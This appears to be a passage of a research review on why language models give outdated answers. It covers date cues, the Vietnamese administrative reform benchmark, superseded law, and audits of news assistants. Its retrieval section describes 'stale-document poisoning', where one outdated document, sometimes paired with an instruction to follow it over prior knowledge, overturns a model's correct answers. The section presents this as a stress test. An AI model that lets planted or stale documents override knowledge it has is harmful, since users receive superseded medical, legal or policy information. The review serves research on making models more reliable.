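If a developer puts today's date in an assistant's system prompt, the model will usually give the right year when asked. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that other parts of its behaviour may still reflect an earlier year.

They measured the year a model treats as current in two ways. For the *declarative* year, they asked the model for the current year, using ten different prompts. For the *associative* year, they had the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there". Continuing with "was" or "were" indicates that the model treats the year as past, and continuing with "is", "are" or "will" indicates that it treats the year as present or future. The associative year is the first year for which the present and future forms are together more likely than the past forms.

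Across 13 models that had not been further trained on instructions, the associative year was off from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method from *Dated Data*. The two methods measure different things, since verb tense shows roughly where a model's training data ends, while perplexity shows which version of a text the model predicts best. The results fit the idea that a model can be trained on text up to 2023 and still predict the wording of 2019 better than later wording.

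Models learn the two years at different stages. The smaller OLMo2 model acquired its associative year while learning to predict text. At that point, its declarative year still varied by about 15 years between prompts. After training on instructions, the model answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the instruction data, the model answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

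A system prompt has a similarly uneven effect. The researchers trained a version of the smaller OLMo2 model to expect a system prompt, then tested it with prompts that gave the current year as each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the year correctly in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its associative year matched in only six (1.7%). Results for other models varied.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Verb tense matched the prompt |
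|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The two tasks also seem to depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, the choice of tense depended on activations at the year in the phrase, much as when a model recalls a fact about a person or place. The researchers found no such consistent process for the stated year. Editing the model's weights could change either the tense or the stated year, but an edit to one left the other almost unchanged.

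Suppose a model's training data ends in early 2025 and its system prompt gives the date as December 2026. If a user asks for the year, the model correctly answers 2026, because it has learned to take the date from the prompt. But if the user asks about California, it might still write "In 2026 there will be new rules for AI developers", as if it were still early 2025, when its training data ends.

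The study doesn't show that a model chooses its facts in the same way as its verb tenses. When the researchers replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", the models mostly used the past tense even for events in the future. The associative year may therefore be a habit tied to numbers that look like years rather than a general sense of the present. The low match rates are also averages over targets as remote as 1900 and 2250, so they don't show how well models move forward by only a year or two, which is what an assistant normally needs.

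Tests in the opposite direction provide more direct evidence that a date in the prompt doesn't fully control recall. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told Llama 3.3 70B to ignore everything after a given year and asked whether certain later events had ever happened. The model could date all of these events correctly without this instruction, but it still used the later knowledge in about 28% of cases when given a basic instruction.

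## Experiments in which models answer from memory

No published experiment appears to have measured how often language models give outdated answers about AI institutes, AI laws or company safety policies. The closest one concerns Vietnam, whose government redrew the country's provinces and wards in a single day. Other experiments deal with office-holders, cloud-computing services, disease reports, and Vietnamese and Bangladeshi law. They show how models handle similar changes, and how much the measured rates of outdated answers depend on the wording of the question and the way researchers count.

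### A country that changed its map in one day

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) presents 7,995 questions based on this reform. A script generated them from official tables that match each old unit to its successor, so the right answers don't depend on anyone's judgement.

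A typical question is which province the commune of Hòa Hiệp, in the Xuyên Mộc district of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, belongs to. The answer was Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu until 30 June 2025 and has since been Ho Chi Minh City, which absorbed that province. An official act changed the answer on a known date, as when an AI institute is renamed, and years of earlier documents still contain the old answer.

The reform left 11 provinces and a small number of wards unchanged. Phan and Nguyen also asked about these units as a control. A model with little knowledge of Vietnamese geography should do badly on changed and unchanged units alike, while a model with outdated knowledge should fail only on the changed ones.

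Seven small models that didn't know about the reform followed the second pattern. They answered 73–91% of questions correctly when neither the ward nor its province had changed, but at most 1% when both had. When both had changed, 88–95% of their answers would have been correct before the reform. The control is imperfect because its questions include the unit's name, and a model can sometimes score well by repeating it.

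### Knowing the reform without using it

The main experiment used short questions in three forms, which differ only in their opening words.

| Form | Opening words | What they tell the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Nothing about time |
| Dated | "As of", then a month and year after the reform | The date, but not that anything changed |
| Reform named | "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units" | That a change took place |

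Phan and Nguyen used the third form to test each model's knowledge of the reform. They asked about wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name. A model passed if it gave only the new province for at least half of these wards. The researchers set this rule after a pilot but before scoring the final answers.

Naming the reform in the question can also prompt a guess. MiniMax-M3's score rose from 0 to 43%, just below the pass mark, when the question mentioned that a reorganisation had taken place. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models that reacted in the same way stayed between 1% and 8%. A correct answer to the dated question is therefore better evidence that a model already held the newer fact.

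Of the 67 models tested, 20 passed. The true number is probably higher, since two others would have passed if they hadn't returned so many empty answers. Of the 26 models that the researchers ran on their own or rented computers, only one passed.

Fourteen of these 20 models gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to the plain questions. Six models gave only the new province every time when the question included a date, and eight did so every time when it named the reform. The models had learned the newer fact but gave the older one by default.

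The other six did better on plain questions: Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B (55%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (52%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (51%), xAI's Grok-4.7 (41%), Tencent's HY4 (29%) and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna (24%). Muse-Glimmer's score was higher because its chat template, the standard text that surrounds each conversation, includes today's date. Without that date, it was right 9% of the time and gave only the old province 89% of the time.

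Newer models don't necessarily give the current answer by default. Of the 13 Claude models in the study, the four oldest didn't know about the reform. Of the nine later ones, only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered more than 10% of plain questions with the new province alone.

The 11% figure makes some models look worse than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers, but in another 70% it gave the old province and then added that the area had since moved to a different one, so the reader still learns about the reform. Answers that give only the old province, which Phan and Nguyen call "old-only", are more dangerous. Their share ranged from 14% to 100% across the 14 models. Outside the Claude family, hardly any answer named both provinces.

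### Objections to the Vietnamese result

The question about Hòa Hiệp names the old province, so a model could simply copy it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with addresses that omit the province. Nineteen of the 20 models still named only the new province at most 11% of the time, so most of them were recalling the old map.

The possibility that the models took the question literally is harder to rule out. Someone who asks about a ward in an abolished district might want to know which province it used to be in. Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking about wards under their post-reform names, with no district. For names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 49% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers. These last two models seem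 to choose the province based on whether the question uses an old address or a post-reform name, so "default to the old answer" only partly describes their behavior.

Adding a date may improve answers partly for reasons unrelated to time. When the question named the old province, Claude Opus 5.5 put the new province first in 65% of its answers, and adding a meaningless opening phrase raised this to 92%. When the question left the province out, the phrase made little difference to any model, but the word "currently" worked as well as a date for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

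A time cue can also lower accuracy. When given a date or a mention of the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign wards to neighbouring provinces even when the wards had not changed province. Their accuracy on these unchanged wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. A test that covered only changed units would have shown only the improvement.

Models can correctly answer questions about a reform's main changes and still get its details wrong. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the successor of all 29 absorbed provinces without any cue. They gave the correct new name of a renamed ward only 40–65% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. Four weaker models gave the correct new province for most wards but the correct new name for at most 4%.

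### Where the date must stand

Chatbot operators usually give the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can repeat a year given there and still choose its verb tenses as if it were an earlier year. Phan and Nguyen tested whether the same happens with facts, using 80 addresses that leave out the province. The table gives the share of old-only answers, so lower is better. "Reasoning" means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

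| Position of the date | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| System prompt ("Today is …") | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models; 31% for Claude Opus 4.7; 19% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| Question ("As of …") | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |
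| Earlier message, or result from a date tool | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna, the only model tested, when told to call the tool |

Putting the date in the question works much better than putting it in the system prompt. For GPT-6 with reasoning off, the share of old-only answers was 74 points lower with the dated question. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as the time of the conversation, and a date in the question as the period the user is asking about. The two prompts also differ in wording, which contributes to the gap. When the researchers moved the sentence "Today is …" into the question unchanged, it helped six of the eight models.

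The table doesn't represent the answers of two models well when reasoning is on. With the date in the system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces, almost always with the old one first, so a program that extracts only the first province named gets the wrong one, although a person who reads the whole answer gets the right information.

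A date tool didn't help much. With reasoning off, most answers gave only the old province even when the researchers supplied the tool's result. When the models could choose whether to call the tool, five of the six never did. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time.

Reasoning doesn't remove the default either. On plain questions that included the old province, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the new province alone 51% of the time without reasoning and 9% with it, partly because it named both provinces more often when it reasoned. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a date it already has. On dated questions, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 went from 20% without reasoning to 94% with it.

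These figures are less certain than the finding that a default exists. Phan and Nguyen planned the three forms of question and the pass mark in advance, but decided to compare positions only after seeing other results. Most of the figures come from a single run. When they repeated one set of questions three times with four models, the overall rates moved by up to 10 points, and adding "You are a helpful assistant" had shifted some results by as much as 45 points. They calculate that 80 questions can reveal only differences of about 20 points or more. Because the 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces, the answers are not independent, and even 0 old-only answers out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

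Despite these doubts, the gap between system prompt and question is large enough in most models to be credible, but the ranking of individual models may not be reliable.

### Old and new passages side by side

Phan and Nguyen also gave 12 models short passages to answer from. Most were Wikipedia extracts from before and after the reform, or summaries the researchers generated from the official tables. Given only a post-reform passage, the seven small models that didn't know about the reform answered 71–98% of questions correctly. When they also received an older passage from the same kind of source, 14–30% of their answers were outdated. Printing the date on each passage reduced that share by at most 4 percentage points.

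The five models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers only 0–5% of the time when given the same mixture. They may have recognised the newer passage as the current one, but they also came from other developers or were much larger, so their knowledge may not fully explain the difference. Real documents would probably cause more errors, since the generated summaries are shorter and cleaner than most web pages.

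The small models' share of outdated answers rose to between 32% and 62% when the new passage came from Wikipedia and the old one was a generated summary. This could be because the summary states the old fact in one plain sentence, while a Wikipedia extract may surround the new fact with other details. A similar pairing could occur in AI governance, with a short, clear briefing on a superseded deadline next to a long official text that contains the new one.

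### Why another study found rates of 4% to 10%

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in questions about office-holders and found it far less often. They used Wikidata records of 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned to follow instructions.

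They didn't count written answers. For each change they compared how probable the model found the old name and the new name as an answer to the same question. The score of a name *a* after a question *x* is the average log-probability of its tokens, s(*a*, *x*), which keeps long and short names comparable. A case counts as a conflict if it meets three conditions:

- s(old, plain question) > s(new, plain question), so the model prefers the old name by default.
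- s(new, dated question) > s(old, dated question), so a date reverses the preference.
- s(new, dated question) ≥ −3, so the model finds the new name reasonably likely. A score of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5% per token.

The rate is the number of conflicts divided by the number of changes that meet the last condition. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 5,780 of the 8,746 changes (66.1%) met it, and 596 of those were conflicts, a rate of 10.3%. The other three models had rates between 4.1% and 8.5%.

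The low rates partly reflect this definition. If every change is counted and the only test is which name scores higher on a plain question, the old name scores higher in 53–54% of cases in all four models. The definition excludes most of these cases, either because the model assigns the new name too low a probability or because adding a date to the question doesn't reverse the order. The 53–54% figures also suggest that the comparison is noisy, since a model that had no information about either person would favor the old name about 50% of the time.

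However, the definition can't explain the whole difference. Under a similar rule, a model in the Vietnamese test would have a rate close to 100% if it never named the new province in answer to a plain question and always named it when the question included a date. Several other differences between the studies probably matter too.

One is that many of the office-holders had changed years before the models' training data ended, so the new names had time to accumulate in the text. The Vietnamese reform took effect in July 2025, so training data that covers it probably includes only months of documents that use the new map. Another is that the Vietnamese changes were all part of one reform. A model that answers from the old map for one ward is likely to do so for the next, which pushes its rate towards 0 or 100%. The office-holders changed for unrelated reasons, so a model can be up to date on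 one and behind on another.

Chatbots in the Vietnamese test wrote their own answers, whereas the percentages from Hossain and colleagues measure which of two given names a model preferred. When Hossain and colleagues let their models write freely, the models often produced definitions or other text without any name, and no cue reliably got them to give the newer name. The percentages therefore don't closely reflect what a chatbot user would see.

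The two studies do agree on the effect of a date. Adding one at the start of the question made the new name win in 61–81% of the conflicts. This result is less independent than it looks, because the researchers had selected conflicts in which a slightly different wording of the date had already worked. In the other 19–39%, the effect disappeared with the small change in wording. An instruction to answer with "the current, most up-to-date fact" worked in only 15–42%.

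Hossain and colleagues also looked for the preference inside the models. They took a model's activations at one layer, at the last word of the question with a date, and copied them into its processing of the question without a date. At the best layer, the models then ranked the new name above the old one in 72–85% of conflicts. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers, computed from the average effect of a date, had the same result in 29–62% of conflicts, compared with 18–31% for a random pattern of the same size. These results support the view that the models had learned the newer fact but ranked it lower.

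Hossain and colleagues found it much harder to recognise in advance the few questions on which a model knows the newer fact but prefers the older one. A probe trained to find them scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Elbadry and colleagues' probes did better, but they only had to find facts that had changed since a model's cutoff. Knowing where another model went wrong does not help either, since only six of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in at least one model did so in all four.

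### Choosing the right answer and writing it

Cloud services resemble company policies in that they keep their names while their limits and functions change. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses 922 questions built from update notices for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question is about how many days of past data a customer can retrieve from Amazon Connect, a call-centre service.

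A language model grouped the notices by topic, picked out details that had changed over time and wrote questions about them. The researchers then set the correct answers separately for each of 12 models, using only documents published before that model's stated cutoff. This avoids penalizing a model for missing updates published after that date, but it may still penalize a model for missing earlier updates that were not in its training data.

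Each question came in several formats. The models were right 12–51% of the time when they wrote the answer themselves and 53–76% of the time when they chose from a list that included older answers. In 32–45% of cases, a model wrote an outdated answer but chose the current one from the list.

Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the newer facts are in the models' memory but that the models often fail to recall them unprompted. The Vietnamese result fits this conclusion, although part of the 32–45% comes from guessing, which is sometimes right by chance and may be easier when some options look more current than others. Even so, the gap shows that multiple-choice tests can make a model look much more up to date than it is in the answers it gives users.

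Phan and Nguyen, who reviewed earlier work, report that a date hint barely changed accuracy on the cloud and disease questions. In another test, on Wikidata facts that changed in 2025, stating the date and the model's cutoff brought mostly small gains. A model may have learned that a limit is 90 days without learning when it took effect, in which case a date does not help it. This may be why dates helped less on these questions than on the Vietnamese reform, which has a single well-publicised date that applies to every ward.

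### Amended and superseded law

In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Bangladesh's customs rules. They collected 644 official documents issued between 1969 and 2025, most of them orders that amend earlier orders, and wrote 3,050 questions. An answer that calls for one date scores zero if the model gets that date wrong.

| Task, from memory | Correct answers across nine models |
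|---|---|
| Choose the right order, code or date from four options | 49–70% |
| State a value from one named order | 30–42% |
| State the value in force on a given date | 29–46% |
| Work out a date ("three years later") and state the value then in force | 4–12% |
| Put several orders in sequence | 17–27% |

Models again did better when they could choose from a list, but the tasks used different questions, so their scores cannot be compared directly as they could for cloud services. Random guessing would give 25% on the four-option task.

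The table doesn't show how often the models gave a superseded rule. The models scored about the same on questions about one named order as on questions about the rule in force on a given date, which suggests that finding the right version was not the main difficulty. They probably didn't know many of these orders. Sobhani and colleagues also warn that a low score may mean a document was missing from the training data.

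In another task, models judged whether a statement about a rule was accurate. GPT-5.2 rejected 92% of the statements that contained an altered detail, but it judged only 59% of all the statements correctly, so it must have been wrong about more than two-fifths of the accurate ones. On average, the nine models spotted 79% of the altered statements but identified the altered detail only 19% of the time. When a model answers "no" to "Is this still the law?", the answer may therefore reflect a tendency to reject statements more than knowledge of the law.

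Evidence that models choose superseded laws over current ones comes from Vietnam. *VLegal-Bench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a broad test of Vietnamese legal knowledge that names frequent revisions as one of its challenges. Phan and Nguyen report that a later version of the work, *Benchmarking Vietnamese Legal Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found "recency blindness", in which models asked to predict the applicable article picked outdated legislation over instruments from 2024 and 2025. Phan and Nguyen give no rate. Models that had never learned the newer instruments would be expected to make the same errors, so this finding alone doesn't show that models default to the old answer when they know the newer one.

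There is even less evidence about court decisions. *The AI Barrister Flight Simulator*, a test that links statutes, cases and citations in a database, observes that models "ignore temporal precedent chains", the sequence in which later decisions confirm, limit or overrule earlier ones. This observation does not measure how often models cite overruled cases. Court decisions matter less to this report because the record it sets out so far consists mostly of statutes, orders and company documents.

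### From Vietnamese wards to AI institutes

The closest parallel to the Vietnamese reform is the American order of September 2026 that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. Each changed many names through a single official act and left older documents unchanged. Future models may know about the order and still write "CAISI" when a user asks a plain question. If they behave like the models in the Vietnamese test, they should give the current name more often when the date is in the question ("As of December 2026, which US body tests frontier models?") than when it is only in the system prompt.

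As with the EU's postponed deadlines, a date can help only a model that has learned of the change. Most of the models that failed Phan and Nguyen's knowledge test hardly changed their answers in response to any cue.

How users phrase a question could matter as much as the date. "What does the US AI Safety Institute do?" uses the institute's old name, just as an old address contains an abolished district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tended to follow such outdated wording, so they might describe the institute as it was in 2024 even if they would name its successor when asked who tests frontier models today.

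Models can also overcorrect. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 treated wards that hadn't moved as if they had. A model prompted with "after the recent renaming of AI institutes" might likewise invent a new name for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Other differences also make it unsafe to apply the percentages to AI safety institutes. News outlets around the world covered the renaming of the British and American institutes, often in articles that give both names, while few texts mention any one Vietnamese ward. The institutes' newer names should therefore be easier for models to recall. But most Vietnamese wards had one old answer and one new one, whereas the US body has had three names, and a model that no longer gives the first may give the second instead of the third. None of the experiments reports how models choose among three successive names for the same body.

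Company policies resemble the Vietnamese case less than institutes do. Some models in that case knew every merged province but missed many new ward names, so a model may likewise know that Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and still get the conditions for a pause wrong. As with the cloud services, including a date in the question may not help much with such details if the model learned the wording of a clause but not which version it came from.

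## Search, supplied documents and deployed assistants

A model trained before October 2026 can't recall the name CAISSI, but it can read it on NIST's website. Many assistants therefore search the web and give the model what they find, which is a form of retrieval. This works very well when the document is current. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked six open models about medical advice that had changed, then gave them a short statement of the current advice. The models then correctly answered 97–100% of the questions they had previously failed.

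In that test, the researchers had already found the right document, but an assistant has to find it itself and can go wrong at several steps.

### From the question to the wrong page

An assistant may not search at all. "Which US body tests frontier AI models?" looks like a settled question, and a model trained in 2024 can answer it with the old name without checking. In the Vietnamese experiments, five of six models never used a tool that would have given them the date. The tool was not a web search, but the result shows that models can ignore helpful tools.

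If the assistant searches, the model bases its query on information it already has. Asked about current American testing guidelines, it might search for "US AI Safety Institute guidelines". The results would mostly date from 2023 to mid-2025 and use that name, which would make it seem current. A search for "CAISI" could return pages about the renamed US body or the Canadian institute. A query that describes the work, such as "US government frontier AI testing", avoids this problem. Nobody appears to have measured how often assistants search under an old name.

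Even a good query can bring up an old page. A question about what Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires before the company trains a stronger model matches version 2.2 as well as version 3.4. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem using facts that changed in Wikipedia between June and November 2024. Software compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and picked out sentences whose facts had changed. A language model then wrote questions about them, each with a current and an outdated answer. The resulting benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search engine that covers both old and new versions of the articles.

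With ordinary keyword ranking, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When the search engine also ranked recent documents higher, outdated documents appeared for only 50% of questions, but current ones appeared for only 70%. Similarly, when software matched passages by meaning, the version that found more current passages also found more outdated ones.

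Losing current documents is a serious drawback for questions about AI governance, because a page's age is a poor guide to whether it is still accurate. The text of SB 53 dates from September 2025 and is still law, while a news report from August 2026 that calls the US body CAISI is already out of date. A search engine that favours recent pages would penalise the statute more than the news report.

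### Old and new pages together

An assistant that finds both Anthropic's old promise to pause and the narrower promises that replaced it still has to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues tested this choice with 10,000 of their questions. They gave three models one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, then repeated the test with an outdated passage added. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage's last change and an instruction to prefer the most current information.

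| Model | Correct answers without the outdated passage | Correct answers with it | Wrong answers without it | Wrong answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

The remaining answers expressed uncertainty. Adding more irrelevant passages did much less harm than adding one outdated passage, so the losses don't come only from the added length.

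These models date from 2024, and the largest did best. More recent models may do better, as models with prior knowledge of the reform did in the Vietnamese test. HoH is also unusual because its old and new passages are mostly versions of the same article and differ very little. Two versions of a company policy are also this alike, but a government page and an old law-firm briefing are not.

A search that finds only an outdated page can lead a model to give wrong information when it would otherwise have abstained. The three models often expressed uncertainty when the search returned neither a current nor an outdated passage, but they tended to give the old answer confidently when it returned only an outdated one.

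### When an old document overturns a right answer

Ahmed and colleagues asked whether an outdated document can mislead a model that already knows the current answer. They collected 317 "knowledge reversals", in which a newer rule or recommendation replaced an older one. Of these, 100 concern law, 87 medicine, 70 platform policy and 60 software. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

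The researchers first asked each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a single outdated document in the prompt. They called the model "poisoned" if its answer was no longer correct. The poisoning rate is the share of questions the model first answered correctly on which this happened.

| Model | Law | Platform policy | Medicine | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
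| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 54% | 76% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 41% | 85% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 42% | 66% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35% | 41% | 91% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 13% | 89% | 11% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was by far the most capable of these models. On its own, it answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly, yet one old document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It resisted old documents much better in law and platform policy, which are closer to AI governance, but those results come from only 46 legal and 15 policy questions. Ahmed and colleagues treat them as a stress test rather than an estimate of how common the problem is.

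The rates for the four open models come from a prompt that made poisoning more likely. It presented the outdated document as the "most current" documentation and instructed the model to follow that document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. A model that followed the prompt correctly therefore gave a wrong answer.

A test closer to everyday use gave the model only the document's year and did not tell it to follow the document. The old document still overturned 44% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers about law and 41% of those about platform policy, compared with 17% and 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. Each document was a single sentence stating the old recommendation, whereas a real page would contain more clues to its age and more text to distract the model.

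In medicine, adding an instruction to follow the document to the neutral version raised the poisoning rate from 37% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 66% for Llama-3.1-8B. Developers have a good reason to give such instructions, because a model that sticks to its sources should invent less. But the same instructions also make the model more likely to repeat outdated information in those sources.

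As a control, the researchers replaced the outdated medical statement with the current one. No correct answer became wrong, so the mere presence of a document did not cause the errors. The grading is less certain. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 92.5% of a sample of 200, but on only 84% of the sampled answers about platform policy.

In AI governance, poisoning could happen when a user asks whether Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Without a search, a model with recent enough training data might correctly answer that Anthropic replaced its general pledge to pause in February 2026. But if the assistant retrieves only version 2.2 of the policy, the same model could repeat the old pledge, with a link to Anthropic's own website.

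Asking a model whether a document is out of date doesn't reliably stop it from using outdated information. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so the label may reflect a general suspicion of supplied statements. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it no longer correctly answered 35 of the 53 questions it had previously got right.

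### Dates, order and expiry notes

The evidence that putting a date on each document helps is weak. The prompts in HoH already contained dates, and the models still lost 12 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. Dates on the passages also helped little in the Vietnamese test.

The order of the passages made a larger difference, though not always in the same direction. The table below shows the share of correct answers when Ouyang and colleagues supplied only two passages, one current and one outdated.

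| Model | Most relevant first | Newest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 42% | 70% |

Putting the newest passage first helped both Llama models and hurt Qwen2.5-7B, which may give more weight to the last passage. A developer who sorts search results by date would therefore have to test the order on each model they use.

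Ahmed and colleagues found that stating when a document stops applying was a much stronger remedy. They took 50 reversals with a known end date and showed each model the old rule twice, changing only whether the question was set before or after that date. The score was the percentage of old answers before the end date minus the percentage after it. A perfect model would score 100 points, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

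| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The models could have scored low in the first column even if they read dates correctly. A rule from 2019 may still hold in 2026, and a model that hasn't learned of its replacement can't tell from the current date alone whether it still applies. Once the model is given the end date, it only has to compare two dates. The researchers examined the two large models internally and found that some of the components that carried the date's influence to the answer also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

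A policy document can't give its own end date, because nobody knows that date when the document is published. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy could state that it took effect on 14 May 2025, but only a later editor could add that it lapsed on 24 February 2026. Publishers could add end dates to their archived pages. Until they do, developers building an assistant for questions about AI rules could add the end dates themselves from a dated answer key.

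Another approach is to filter out old documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with a collection that held one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their program took the four documents closest in meaning to the question and re-ranked them by this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions that one rule supersedes another

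Recency here is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest in the collection to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, the poisoning rate on legal questions fell from 64% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. On medical questions, it fell from 61% to 56% for Qwen2.5-7B, which could be due to chance, and from 62% to 53% for GPT-4o. More than half of the answers were still wrong in all four cases.

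The re-ranking made little difference when documents had no dates, and when the dates were incorrect it never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates. The formula also uses only the year, so it would treat all five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026 as equally recent. To work for company policies, it would need the exact date each text took effect.

### Assistants answering questions about the news

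The experiments above use prepared documents. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied assistants in public use by having journalists check their answers about the news in general. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

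The journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%. The questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use.

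The report lists outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but gives no separate figure for it. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 20% of answers had major accuracy issues, which include outdated information. Outdated information therefore made at most about a fifth of answers seriously wrong, and probably far fewer, because the 20% also includes answers with invented details or altered quotations.

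Some examples suggest where the assistant failed. Copilot found an old page, a 2006 BBC article, and used it to claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way. Gemini found the right page but didn't use its information. It described a second term for Donald Trump as a possibility while citing a White House page that reflected his re-election. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and said in the same answer that he had died on 21 April 2025.

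Assistants made similar errors after changes of office-holder. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found factual problems in 29% of the answers it checked for its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. One answer still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz succeeded him.

Assistants improved between the BBC's two rounds of testing. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The BBC used some paid versions in the first round and only free ones in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress. However, the samples were small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

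Assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% across the whole 2025 study compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. EBU cites a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, as they began to search the web. This fits the result in HoH that a model is more likely to express uncertainty when it has no document than when it has an outdated one.

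The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a series similar to the work of the EBU and BBC, who do not appear to have published a follow-up in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and checked the answers by hand. Most answers were accurate, but the problems included outdated information presented as current and missed changes to policies or figures. Full Fact's introduction gives no overall rate for such errors.

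TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes an accuracy test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok that began in mid-July 2026. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When asked how much money asylum seekers receive, Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025.

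The asylum rate is the case most like a change in AI rules. A government replaced an official figure but kept the scheme's name, much as legislators postponed deadlines in the EU AI Act. The new figure had been in force for more than a year, so an assistant that searched could have found it. Several chatbots also gave the correct year for England's last major football trophy, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, so a single correct answer doesn't show that an assistant is up to date.

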